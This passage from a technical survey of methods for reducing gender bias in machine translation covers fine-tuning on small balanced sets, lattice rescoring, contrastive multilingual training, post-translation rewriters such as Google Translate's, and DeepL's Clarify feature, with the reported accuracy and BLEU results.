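| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |

The researchers read the lower ΔS values as evidence that languages share part of the encoding of stereotypes. However, the gap between men and women, the other value in each cell, widened every time an edit was applied to another language. With German prompts, stereotyping in Czech fell by 11 points while the gap grew by almost 20. ΔS also falls when a system translates nearly everyone as masculine, which may explain some of the apparent transfer. The figure of 14.4 for German is also uncertain because the paper gives 22.6 elsewhere for what seems to be the same edit.

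Applying the edit in a representation that the languages share may work better. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, note that earlier methods applied directly to a model's representations transferred poorly. They trained a separate network on translated TED talks to map the representations of Aya-expanse, a multilingual model, into a common space, and removed bias there. This improved both the debiasing and its transfer between English, French, German and Dutch. All four are western European languages, and English, German and Dutch are closely related.

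Languages with grammatical gender pose a further problem for methods designed for English. Meade and colleagues warn that many of the methods they compared cannot reduce gender bias in a language such as French. The French word for "table" is feminine and that for "book" is masculine, so a direction computed from masculine and feminine words may partly represent grammar. Removing that direction could cause errors even in sentences that don't mention people.

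## Fine-tuning a trained translation system on a small balanced set

A developer can also train the translation system on the whole, unaltered corpus and then correct the system with a short extra round of training on a small, balanced set of sentences. These sentences teach the system to choose a gender based on words such as "her", without removing information that it needs. Danielle Saunders and Bill Byrne of the University of Cambridge tried this with 388 sentences in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*. Gender accuracy rose far more than in any of the systems that researchers had trained from scratch on balanced data.

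Domain adaptation normally means preparing a general system for one kind of text, such as medical reports. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes gender bias as a domain adaptation problem. Sentences affected by the bias form one domain and all other sentences form another, and the developer wants to improve translation of the first without making translation of the second worse.

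### One template, 194 professions

Every sentence in the set has the form "The [profession] finished [his/her] work." Saunders and Byrne took the professions from the US labour statistics that Prates and colleagues had used, and merged specialised titles, so that industrial engineers and locomotive engineers both became "engineer". Each of the remaining 194 professions appears once with "his" and once with "her". A translation system translated the sentences into each target language, and a person checked the translations. The German pair for "trainer" is "Der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit" and "Die Trainerin beendete ihre Arbeit".

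The English–German system had been trained on about 17.5 million sentence pairs, or 45,000 for every sentence in the new set. Fine-tuning it took less than a minute. This raised accuracy on WinoMT by 18.2 points, from 60.1% to 78.3%, and lowered BLEU by 1.9 points, from 42.7 to 40.8. By comparison, upsampling the whole corpus had raised accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered BLEU by 2.3. Saunders and Byrne also fine-tuned the system on millions of original and gender-swapped pairs, which took hours and raised accuracy only to 64.0%.

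Part of the gain could come from vocabulary, because 86 of the 194 professions also occur in WinoMT. A system that had rarely seen "Entwicklerin" (female developer) might just have learned the word. The researchers therefore replaced the sentences about those 86 professions with others such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still rose by 11.1 points, so more than half of the original gain did not require training on the tested job titles. However, they removed only exact English matches, so the separation was incomplete. "Doctor" could stay in the set if WinoMT contained only "physician", although both can become "Ärztin" in German.

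### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on a narrow set of new examples changes weights it also uses for other text, so it gets worse at what it could do before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The 388 sentences make it likely because they are all short and nearly identical. Saunders and Byrne stopped training when BLEU on a separate set of sentences had dropped by 5%, so the loss of 1.9 points was partly their choice. When they continued until the system had almost fully learned the set, accuracy reached 85.3% but BLEU fell to 36.5.

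They limited the damage with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a charge for changing important weights to the usual training penalty:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L(θ) is the penalty for translation errors on the 388 sentences. θⱼ is the current value of weight j, and θⱼᴮ is its value at the end of the original training. Fⱼ estimates, from a sample of the original data, how sharply translation errors would rise if weight j changed. The developer chooses λ, which sets how strongly the formula penalizes moving the weights away from their original values.

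Suppose a system has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both start at 0, and it translates the balanced set correctly when they add up to 1. Its loss on the set is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Its translations of other text depend heavily on θ₁ (F₁ = 9) and much less on θ₂ (F₂ = 1).

| λ | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum (target: 1) | Estimated damage to other text, 9θ₁² + θ₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
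| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moves both weights equally. With λ at 0.1, most of the change shifts to the less important weight, and the system gets 92% of the way to the target with less than a third of the damage caused by ordinary fine-tuning. With λ at 1, the damage is even smaller, but the system barely gets halfway.

The real results show the same trade-off. Each cell gives WinoMT accuracy followed by BLEU.

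| Fine-tuning | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 / 42.7 | 49.6 / 27.8 | 51.3 / 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3 / 40.8 | 68.6 / 26.7 | 65.7 / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, until almost fully learned | 85.3 / 36.5 | 72.4 / 25.3 | 72.6 / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, with elastic weight consolidation | 74.2 / 42.2 | 67.8 / 27.2 | 65.2 / 23.3 |

In German, the drop in BLEU shrank to 0.5 points, and accuracy was 14.1 points above the starting level, a relative gain of 23.5%. In Spanish and Hebrew, accuracy was less than one point lower with the penalty than with early stopping.

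Naik and colleagues found a simpler remedy in mixing a few hundred random pairs from the original corpus into the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned Microsoft systems that had been trained on 35 to 135 million pairs. Using the 388 sentences alone raised accuracy by 21.0 points in Spanish, 24.7 in French and 15.6 in Italian, so the set still worked on a corpus nearly eight times the size of the German one. BLEU on the newest test set fell by about one point in each language. Adding 200 to 500 random pairs reduced the loss to 0.3 points in Spanish and 0.6 in French, and raised the Italian score above its original level. Compared with using the set alone, the extra pairs lowered accuracy by about one point in Spanish and Italian but six in French.

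The method has also reached commercial products. RWS, which sells translation software, reports in *Reducing gender bias in Neural MT with fine-tuning* that it fine-tuned its English–German and English–Spanish models this way.

### Letting the adapted model choose among gender variants

Forgetting matters less if the fine-tuned model never writes a translation of its own. Saunders and Byrne used it only to choose the gender forms in a translation from the original system, a procedure they call lattice rescoring:

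1. The original system translates the sentence. For "the doctor" it might write "der Arzt".
2. A program looks up every word and adds the forms that differ only in gender. "Der" gains "die", and "Arzt" gains "Ärztin".
3. The program joins these alternatives into a lattice, a compact network in which every path is one possible translation. Two words with two forms each give four paths: "der Arzt", "die Ärztin", "der Ärztin" and "die Arzt".
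4. The fine-tuned model scores the paths against the English sentence, and the program outputs the most probable one.

In symbols, the output is

argmax p(y | x), for y among the gender variants of the original translation

where x is the source sentence and p is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns. Mismatched paths such as "die Arzt" do little harm, because the model finds them improbable.

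Because only gender can change, the developer can use the most heavily fine-tuned model, even though its own German translations had lost 6.2 BLEU points. When this model selected among variants of the original translations, accuracy reached 81.7% and the BLEU score was 42.5, only 0.2 below the original. ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases, fell from 13.4 to 1.5.

The procedure needs only a system's finished translations, so it also works on systems whose owners disclose nothing about how they work. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected in 2019 from four commercial systems.

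| System | German accuracy (%) | Spanish accuracy (%) | Hebrew accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

The best and worst German systems were 25.5 points apart before rescoring and 3.6 points apart afterwards. Final accuracy therefore depended mostly on the fine-tuned model and the list of word forms, and hardly at all on how biased the commercial system had been. Saunders and Byrne give no BLEU scores for the rescored translations.

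Rescoring needs a table of gender forms for the target language, which the researchers built from large word lists and grammar software, and a second translation model that runs on every sentence. It can't repair a translation that used the wrong noun or left the person out, because it only changes the gender of words already in the translation. That is probably why it kept about 85% of the accuracy gain in German but only 58% in Hebrew, where the original system was weak and had trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs.

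### Real sentences from Wikipedia

Templates teach a system very little about how people write, so real sentences might be better. In *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) extracted English–Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, roughly 27,000 about women and 47,000 about men. They deleted 20,000 of the pairs about men, which left a balanced set of 54,000. To keep the system from forgetting its earlier training, they mixed in some or all of the two million Europarl pairs it was originally trained on.

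| Training | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy (%) | Stereotypical cases (%) | Non-stereotypical cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl only | 26.9 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| Europarl and biographies together, from scratch | 28.4 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.5 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and 30% of Europarl | 28.8 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and all of Europarl | 28.7 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 44.5 |

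Translation quality improved, mostly because of the additional text, since a system trained from scratch on the same data did nearly as well. Accuracy rose by only 3.2 points over the Europarl system, and nearly all of that gain came from stereotypical cases, such as female nurses. The best system gained 0.2 points on anti-stereotypical cases, so the gap between the two kinds of case more than doubled, from 9.2 to 21.8 points.

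Saunders and Byrne had gained 19 points in the same language pair with 388 artificial sentences, although their system had trained on a different corpus. The most likely explanation is that the biographies are balanced overall but not within each occupation, so fine-tuning reinforces the links between jobs and gender. In the template set, every profession occurs equally often with each pronoun, and the two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun. Costa-jussà and de Jorge themselves name an equal distribution of professions as the next step.

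Balancing real sentences within occupations leaves very little text. Costa-jussà and colleagues began with 15,421 people who had Wikipedia biographies in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. After they matched the sentences across all four languages and balanced the occupations, 286 people and 524 sentences remained. For English and Swahili alone, they ended up with 730 sentences.

### One correction for many languages

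A multilingual system translates into dozens of languages with one set of weights, so a correction for one language might carry over to the others. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) describes a fine-tuning method designed for this purpose, which acts on the encoder that all target languages share.

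They first selected English sentences that contained words for only one gender, then deleted some until both genders were equally common. During fine-tuning, the method compares the encoder's representations of the sentences in each small group it processes. For a sentence with representation h, the extra penalty is

−Σ log [ e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(h, h*)/τ) ]

where h⁺ stands for a sentence of the same gender, h* for any sentence in the comparison, sim for the similarity of two representations, and τ for a constant that sets how much differences in similarity count. Suppose a sentence about a woman has a similarity of 0.9 to another about a woman and 0.8 to one about a man, and τ is 0.1. The penalty is 0.31. If the similarity to the sentence about the man falls to 0.2, the penalty drops below 0.001. The training therefore pushes sentences about men and women apart inside the encoder,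 the opposite of what adversarial training does. Two further terms guard against forgetting: the ordinary translation penalty, and one for departing from the original model's output.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned SMaLL-100, a compact multilingual system, only on English–German pairs but also tested it on other target languages. They also fine-tuned the same system on the 388 German sentences. They used two tests, WinoMT and MT-GenEval, which has more realistic sentences. They counted a translation as correct only if it contained words specific to the right gender and none specific to the wrong one.

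| Fine-tuning (accuracy, %) | WinoMT, German | WinoMT, nine other languages | MT-GenEval, German | MT-GenEval, seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 42.3 |
| Balanced selection from an ordinary corpus | 72.9 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| 388 sentences | 78.0 | 52.7 | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| Contrastive method | 84.7 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning on the 388 sentences gained 20.6 points in German but only 7.7 in languages outside the set. The contrastive method gained 27.3 points in German and 20.5 in the other languages, with no loss of BLEU. Training on English–Turkish pairs worked nearly as well as training on English–German pairs, averaging 3.6 points lower, even though Turkish has no grammatical gender. The system must therefore have learned mainly from the English side.

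Two larger systems also improved, though their BLEU scores fell by about half a point. For the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, average accuracy over ten languages rose from 61.7% to 78.2%, and ΔS fell from 24.5 to 6.1. Better systems still need such a correction. Across seven models, Lee and colleagues found that gender accuracy rose with translation quality (a correlation of 0.98), but so did the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases (0.91).

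### What the template does not teach

In the same table, fine-tuning on the 388 sentences raised the German score by 20.6 points on WinoMT, whose sentences pair a job title with a pronoun much as the template does, but by only 4.0 points on the more realistic sentences of MT-GenEval. MT-GenEval's stricter scoring accounts for some of the difference, but the contrastive method gained 13.0 points under the same rules. The WinoMT gain may therefore partly reflect the similar sentence structure. Removing shared job titles from the set, as Saunders and Byrne did, controls for vocabulary but not for structure.

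The template also mentions only one person, which may encourage systems to give everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender, an error that Naik and colleagues saw in all three of their languages. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, tested for this error by counting how often a system gave the pronoun's gender to the second person in a WinoMT sentence, whom the standard scoring ignores.

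They compared the template set with a second set, in which most sentences mention two people of different genders and a gender tag follows each job title. At test time, a tag marked the person the pronoun referred to. All the fine-tuned models in the table chose among gender variants of the original translations.

| Fine-tuning set | German accuracy (%) | Second person matches pronoun, German (change in points) | Spanish accuracy (%) | Second person matches pronoun, Spanish (change in points) |
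|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| Template, one person | 82.3 | +27.4 | 66.3 | +29.7 |
| Two people, correct tags | 77.4 | +1.1 | 80.6 | +0.3 |
| Two people, tags from software | 79.9 | +3.7 | 77.7 | +6.4 |
| Two people, no tags at test time | 57.5 | −5.8 | 47.9 | −2.5 |

After training on the template, the systems applied the pronoun's gender to the other person in the sentence more often than to the person it referred to. Much of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore come from applying that gender to everyone mentioned.

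The tagged sentences almost eliminated the problem, and accuracy stayed high when RoBERTa, a language model, supplied the tags. Without tags, the improvement disappeared. A developer who uses this version needs a separate program to determine who "she" refers to in every sentence, and the translation can be no more accurate than that program's answer.

Adding languages takes little work by comparison. A hundred target languages would need 38,800 translated sentences, which people could check in about 650 hours at a minute each. Covering other kinds of sentences is harder. The template has no relatives, names or speakers who describe themselves, so a system trained on it gets no practice choosing between the Italian "sono contento" and "sono contenta" (I am happy). Covering these too would take many more templates, and each would need its own translation.

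The original set also covers only men and women. Saunders and colleagues sketched an extension with sentences such as "The trainer finished their work". Because Spanish and German have no settled neutral forms, the translations contain placeholders for the article and the noun ending, which a developer could later replace with a convention such as the Spanish "-e" or "-x". Real text would not supply enough examples, since Costa-jussà and colleagues found very few people on Wikipedia whose recorded gender was neither man nor woman.

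### Fine-tuning language models that translate

Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, which still need correction. In the Basque tests by Murillo and colleagues, these models generally matched Basque labour statistics less closely than models trained or fine-tuned for translation did.

Two recent papers go beyond the template. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a method that selects part of a speech-translation model's own training data, has GPT-4 rewrite it to suit the speaker's gender, and fine-tunes the model on the result. A language model can produce far more varied sentences than a template can. *Translate With Care* (2025) addresses neutral pronouns, which the 388 sentences do not cover. In its first tests, every system, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, translated them with near-zero accuracy. The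 researchers then fine-tuned mBART-50, a multilingual translation model, on Turkish, Persian and Indonesian examples, and also evaluated it on Estonian and Azerbaijani to see whether the correction would transfer.

The most detailed experiment with a language model suggests that a small set can do more harm to such a model than to a translation system. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) tried to get models to name women as well as men, or use neutral wording, instead of using the Polish masculine for everyone. They fine-tuned Bielik-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, on 1,728 human-written pairs of English and gender-inclusive Polish from European legal acts. They used LoRA, which offers another protection against forgetting because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small number of added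 ones.

From Polish into English, BLEU rose from 47.6 to 55.2. From English into Polish, where the model has to produce the inclusive forms, it fell from 41.5 to 34.3. Wróblewska and Żuk concluded that the set was too small and too uniform. They built a larger set of about 23,500 items by pairing other inclusive Polish texts with machine-translated English. On new examples of the same kind, the model trained on this set had a BLEU score of 46.6 instead of 21.2. On the human-written test, its score into Polish was still 34.3, compared with 41.5 for the untuned model.

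BLEU measures performance on this task poorly, because a Polish translator can include women in several equally good ways and the reference translation uses only one. In a sample of 114 translations, high-BLEU and low-BLEU translations differed much less in human ratings of inclusivity than in ratings of completeness. But the reference translations were inclusive, which should have favoured the fine-tuned model, so the seven-point drop in BLEU probably reflects some real damage to translation quality. Performance outside translation fell only slightly, from 56.6% to 55.9% accuracy on a Polish test of 18,800 general-knowledge questions.

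## Correcting gender after translation

Fine-tuning can teach a translation system to take gender from a word like "her", but many sentences, such as the Turkish "O bir doktor" (he or she is a doctor), contain no such clue. Developers can instead add a second version of the translation or remove the gendered words after the system has finished. They usually do this with a rewriter that edits the finished translation rather than the training text. Savoldi and colleagues counted ten papers that take this approach, and Google Translate adopted it in 2020.

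### Google's first design

In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. For single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, Google only had to add genders to its dictionary. Whole sentences were harder, and Google started with Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps:

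1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish query leaves a person's gender open.
2. If it does, the translation system produces a feminine, a masculine and a default translation.
3. A checking program decides whether to show the feminine and masculine versions or only the default.

Turkish speakers often leave the pronoun out, so the classifier could not rely on finding neutral pronouns. For example, "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun but can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained a neural network on thousands of Turkish examples that people had labelled as neutral or not, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries could have both translations.

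To produce the two versions, Google divided its parallel corpus into sentences with feminine words, masculine words or neither. During training, a marker before the source sentence indicated the translation's intended gender. The finished system produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Google's procedure covered only about 60% of the eligible queries, mostly because it discarded any pair of translations that differed in more than gender. The feminine and masculine versions drew on different training sentences, so they could also differ in other ways, with "really" in one and "actually" in the other.

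A rough calculation shows why such a strict check is hard to pass. If the two versions agree on each ungendered word 95% of the time, a sentence with ten such words passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 passes about 36% of the time. Better translation models would raise the 95%, but longer sentences would still fail more often.

The design did not scale. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that it missed up to 40% of eligible queries as Google extended it to more languages. Each new source language also needed its own classifier, which required a lot of labelled data. Google nevertheless used the design for English into Spanish, its most popular language pair.

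### Rewriting the English translation

The 2020 design translates first and looks for gender afterwards:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. A program checks whether a neutral source phrase has become a gendered one, as when the Finnish "hän" becomes "he".
3. If so, a rewriter produces the other version, turning "He is a doctor" into "She is a doctor".
4. A final check confirms that the two versions differ only in gender.

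Because the rewriter starts from the finished translation and copies most of it, the two versions seldom differ in anything but gender. It also works only on English text, so the same rewriter can be used for any source language. Google no longer needed a neutrality classifier for languages such as Finnish, whose pronouns never mark gender. It added Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and moved Turkish to the new design.

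Training the rewriter required millions of English sentences in matching masculine and feminine versions, and no such dataset existed. Google created one by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", a program would turn "She called her brother" into both "He called him brother" and "He called his brother". A language model trained on millions of English sentences then picked the more probable version. Google preferred this method to grammar software because grammar software needs labelled training sentences in every language.

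It trained a small, single-layer Transformer on the resulting pairs in both directions. It also varied the punctuation and capitalization, since users type carelessly. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. When Google Translate showed two versions, doing so was correct 97% of the time on average.

Google's main measure was what it called bias reduction. It counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the source did not specify, and compared the old and new systems:

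bias reduction = (b_old − b_new) / b_old

Here b is the share of translations that make such a choice. If b falls from 90% with the old system to 45% with the new one, the reduction is 50%. For translation into English, the reduction was at least 90% from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. From Turkish, it rose from 60% under the 2018 design to 95%. If b started at 90%, a 95% reduction would leave 4.5% of translations biased.

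Bias reduction here is mostly a measure of coverage. If a system used to choose a gender for every neutral query and now shows both versions for 60% of them, its bias reduction is 60%. That is presumably why the 2018 Turkish design has the same figure for both. The measure does not depend on which gender the system picks in the remaining cases, so it could still make every doctor male and every nurse female. It also leaves out sentences like those in WinoMT, where the source states the gender and the system gets it wrong.

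Google's rewriter has supported Finnish since 2020, but in February 2025 Google Translate still gave Savoldi and colleagues a male doctor and a female nurse when they translated a two-sentence Finnish text about two people. This may be because the rewriter could handle only one sentence at a time. That was its limit in 2020, when Google described document-level translation as future work.

### What Google Translate and DeepL offer in 2026

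Google says users can get feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer, but it does not name the languages. The language pairs it announced for sentences in 2018 and 2020 were Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and English into Spanish. The versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so the feminine one comes first in English. A message warns users when Google Translate may be showing only one of several possible genders.

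The feature spread slowly even within Google's products, reaching the iPhone app about three years after the website, according to Pocketnow's *Google Translate can now suggest gender-specific translations*. In February 2026, Google Translate began using Gemini, Google's language model, to offer alternative wordings with advice on when to use each. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) presents these as help with idioms and tone, not gender.

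DeepL's Clarify feature instead asks the user about ambiguous passages, including about people's gender. In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, company designer Freddie Sukprasong explains that customers had complained about gender before the feature existed, for instance when a neutral English "doctor" became gendered in German. At launch, heise online's *DeepL* reported that Clarify was available to paying customers, worked between German and English, and would soon cover more languages. In 2026, DeepL's *Clarify* still lists only English and German, although DeepL translates more than 100 languages.

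DeepL's customers can also write their own instructions, which DeepL accepts in far more languages (32, including Arabic, Hebrew and Polish). DeepL's developer guide, *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior*, gives the example of asking for gender-neutral job titles where the target language has them. It advises against "Handle gender appropriately" as too vague. DeepL applies each instruction passage by passage and warns that instructions are unreliable when they depend on the whole text, so an instruction may not keep one person's gender the same throughout a report.

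| Feature | Languages | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, single words | Several | A feminine and a masculine translation |
| Google Translate, short phrases and sentences | Fewer | A feminine and a masculine translation |
| DeepL Clarify | English and German | Questions about gender and other ambiguities |
| DeepL, rules written by the customer | 32 | One translation that follows the rules |

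Customers of other translation services can buy the correction separately. Fairslator changes the gender of words for people in a finished text, along with any articles, adjectives and pronouns that have to agree. It turns the French "Je suis un bon étudiant" (I am a good student, said by a man) into "Je suis une bonne étudiante". It can also produce newly coined neutral forms for mixed groups.

### How many translations a sentence can have

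Showing two versions is enough for a sentence about one person if the only choices are masculine and feminine. With n people of unknown gender, there are 2ⁿ correct translations, or 3ⁿ if each person can also take a neutral form. Savoldi and colleagues give the example "The professor helped the kid". In Spanish, the professor can be "profesor", "profesora" or the newer "profesore", and the kid can be "niño", "niña" or "niñe", which makes nine translations.

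| People of unknown gender | Two forms each | Three forms each | Share of the two-form translations that "all masculine" and "all feminine" cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 0.2% |

Some words have more than three forms. Vanmassenhove lists four French translations of "teacher": "enseignant", "enseignante", the combined "enseignant-e" and "le personnel enseignant" (teaching staff). With four options for each, a sentence that refers separately to three teachers would have 64 translations.

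Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, point out that earlier systems offered only two versions of a sentence, one with everybody masculine and one with everybody feminine. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", a user who needed a male secretary and a female boss would find neither version correct. The researchers, most of them at Apple, built a system that lets the user choose for each person. Instead of writing out four Spanish sentences, it writes one sentence with choices in it:

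(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Choosing freely at all three points would give eight sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as one that calls a male secretary "enojada". The system therefore links each choice to an English word. The secretary's title and the adjective for "angry" both depend on "secretary", so they change together, and the user makes two decisions instead of three. A text about 20 people of unknown gender, with two possible forms for each person, has more than a million versions, but the user makes only 20 decisions.

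The translation model learns to write both forms itself, with markers around them. It also learns the links, through an addition to the usual training penalty:

L = L_translation − (λ/k) Σ log Pᵢ

The sentence has k choices, and Pᵢ is the share of attention that one part of the model gives to the correct English word when writing choice i. The constant λ sets how much weight the links get. If the correct word is "secretary", the choice adds 0.1 to the sum when that word gets 90% of the attention and 2.3 when it gets 10%.

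Ordinary parallel corpora contain no such choices, so Garg and colleagues add them automatically:

1. A language model trained to label words marks the people in the English sentence whose gender is open.
2. A second model turns the human translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version. This can be a translation model restricted to gender variants, as in lattice rescoring, or a prompted language model.
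3. A program merges the two versions and turns each difference into a choice.
4. The last step links each choice to the person it describes.

Garg and colleagues published about 12,000 labelled sentences and 50,000 sentence pairs with gender choices for each of five language pairs, all from English. They report that their models also work for other language pairs and that the translations take no extra computing steps. The system should offer no choice when the sentence already specifies the person's gender, as in "She is a boss". It does not cover non-binary forms.

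Building the choices into the translation model requires access to that model. The four steps above need only a source sentence and its translation, so a developer could run them on the output of a closed system, though they would add a delay.

### Rewriting into neutral English

A translation into English can avoid specifying gender by using "they". *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) replaces "he" and "she" with "they" and corrects the verb, so that "she works" becomes "they work". It uses grammar software to determine whether "her" should become "them" or "their". It can also use word lists to replace nouns such as "chairwoman" and "freshman".

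They then ran this program on 2.26 million sentences from Reddit and trained a neural rewriter to reproduce its output. Training took 6.2 hours. On 4,167 test sentences, the rule-based program made 88 errors and the neural rewriter made 14. Many of the program's errors were wrong verb forms or came from treating "he's worked" as "he is worked".

These rewriters are accurate because English marks gender in few words, but the neutral version can omit information. "They" is a fair translation of the gender-neutral Finnish "hän", but if a German source calls the doctor "Ärztin" (female doctor), changing "she" to "they" removes something the writer stated. The rewriter processes only the English, so another program has to check the source first. The rewriter also changes every "he" and "she" in a sentence and cannot yet keep one person's pronouns while changing another's.

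### Training a German rewriter in reverse

Making a sentence gender-neutral takes many more changes in German than in English. In "The policemen search for a capable leader", only "policemen" has to be replaced. In German, "Die Polizisten suchen einen fähigen Leiter" becomes "Die Polizist\*innen suchen eine\*n fähige\*n Leiter\*in", which changes four of the six words. The asterisk is one of several ways to include all genders. "Leiter" can also mean "ladder", so rewriting ordinary German by rule requires identifying which nouns refer to people.

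Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, avoided writing such rules by working backwards from inclusive text. They searched a large web corpus for German sentences already written in inclusive language, which simple search patterns can find because of its unusual spelling. They translated these sentences into English and back with two ordinary translation models. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the inclusive forms came back as masculine ones. A rewriter could then learn to turn the biased version of each sentence into the inclusive one.

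Automatic changes introduce errors into the training sentences. These errors do less harm in the biased sentences, which are the rewriter's input, than in the inclusive sentences, which it learns to produce. Amrhein and colleagues also copied only the masculine words from the back-translation into the original sentence, so that the rewriter would not learn to change anything else.

This gave 8.8 million sentence pairs, but they had too few singular nouns and feminine forms. A language model wrote additional sentences with singular nouns, and a translation model fine-tuned to follow gender tags supplied more feminine forms. The table shows the word error rate, the percentage of words that differ from a correct inclusive version.

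| Treatment of the German text | Sentences that need changes (%) | Sentences that do not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.56 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based program | 15.01 | 0.17 |
| Reverse-trained rewriter, simplest version | 17.95 | 0.13 |
| Reverse-trained rewriter, all improvements | 13.18 | 0.17 |

The best rewriter removed only about a third of the errors. By comparison, the group's English rewriter lowered the error rate from 10.72% to 0.43% on one test. The German rule-based program handled masculine forms better than the rewriter, but its changes to feminine forms were worse than making no changes.

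To test whether such imperfect text is useful, Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each of six German paragraphs was gender-fair. The original paragraphs averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. Asked about errors, 68% disagreed that error-free text without inclusive wording is better than inclusive text with errors. The researchers recruited the volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination, so they don't represent German speakers in general, but they do resemble the people most likely to use such a rewriter.

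### What a new language requires

The designs differ most in what a developer has to collect before adding a language.

| Design | What a new language requires |
|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Thousands of labelled queries in the source language, and a parallel corpus divided by gender |
| Google, 2020 | Very little for a genderless source language translated into English. For a new target language, a large body of text, pairs of gendered words and a language model |
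| Neutral rewriter (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | Widely accepted neutral forms, rules for using them and grammar software |
| Reverse-trained rewriter (Amrhein and colleagues) | Plenty of text in inclusive language, search patterns to find it, and translation models to and from a language that marks little gender |
| Choices for each person (Garg and colleagues) | Labelled source sentences and about 50,000 sentence pairs with choices, or possibly nothing if a related language pair already has them |

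Google's gains in 2020 came from the easiest case, translating from many languages into English, where swapping pronouns is enough to correct gender. Correcting a translation from English into Polish or Arabic requires changing nouns, adjectives and sometimes verbs, and a rewriter for Polish will not work for Arabic.

The reverse method removes most of the grammar work, but it needs enough inclusive text written by people. Amrhein and colleagues do not know how much is enough. German has millions of such sentences on the web. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that few languages have settled on neutral pronouns and endings, and without these a neutral rewriter has nothing to learn from. A system can still offer masculine and feminine alternatives in those languages.

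### The case for correcting the output

Correction needs no access to the training data or the translation model, so it works on a system that another company owns. A rewriter also requires few resources compared with a translation system trained on millions of sentence pairs. Developers can replace the rewriter when usage changes.

Correcting gender after translation is most useful for ambiguous sentences. If a sentence doesn't reveal a doctor's gender, the system can show two versions or ask the user. The person who knows the doctor's gender then decides, so nobody has to settle which single answer would be unbiased.

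Long documents weaken this advantage. A document may state a person's gender only once, several paragraphs away from the sentence being rewritten, but Savoldi and colleagues found that 118 of the 133 papers they reviewed worked on isolated sentences. A rewriter that handles each sentence separately can also make the same person a woman in one sentence and a man in the next. If it succeeds in 99% of sentences and its errors are independent, a text that mentions someone in 20 sentences will be consistent only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

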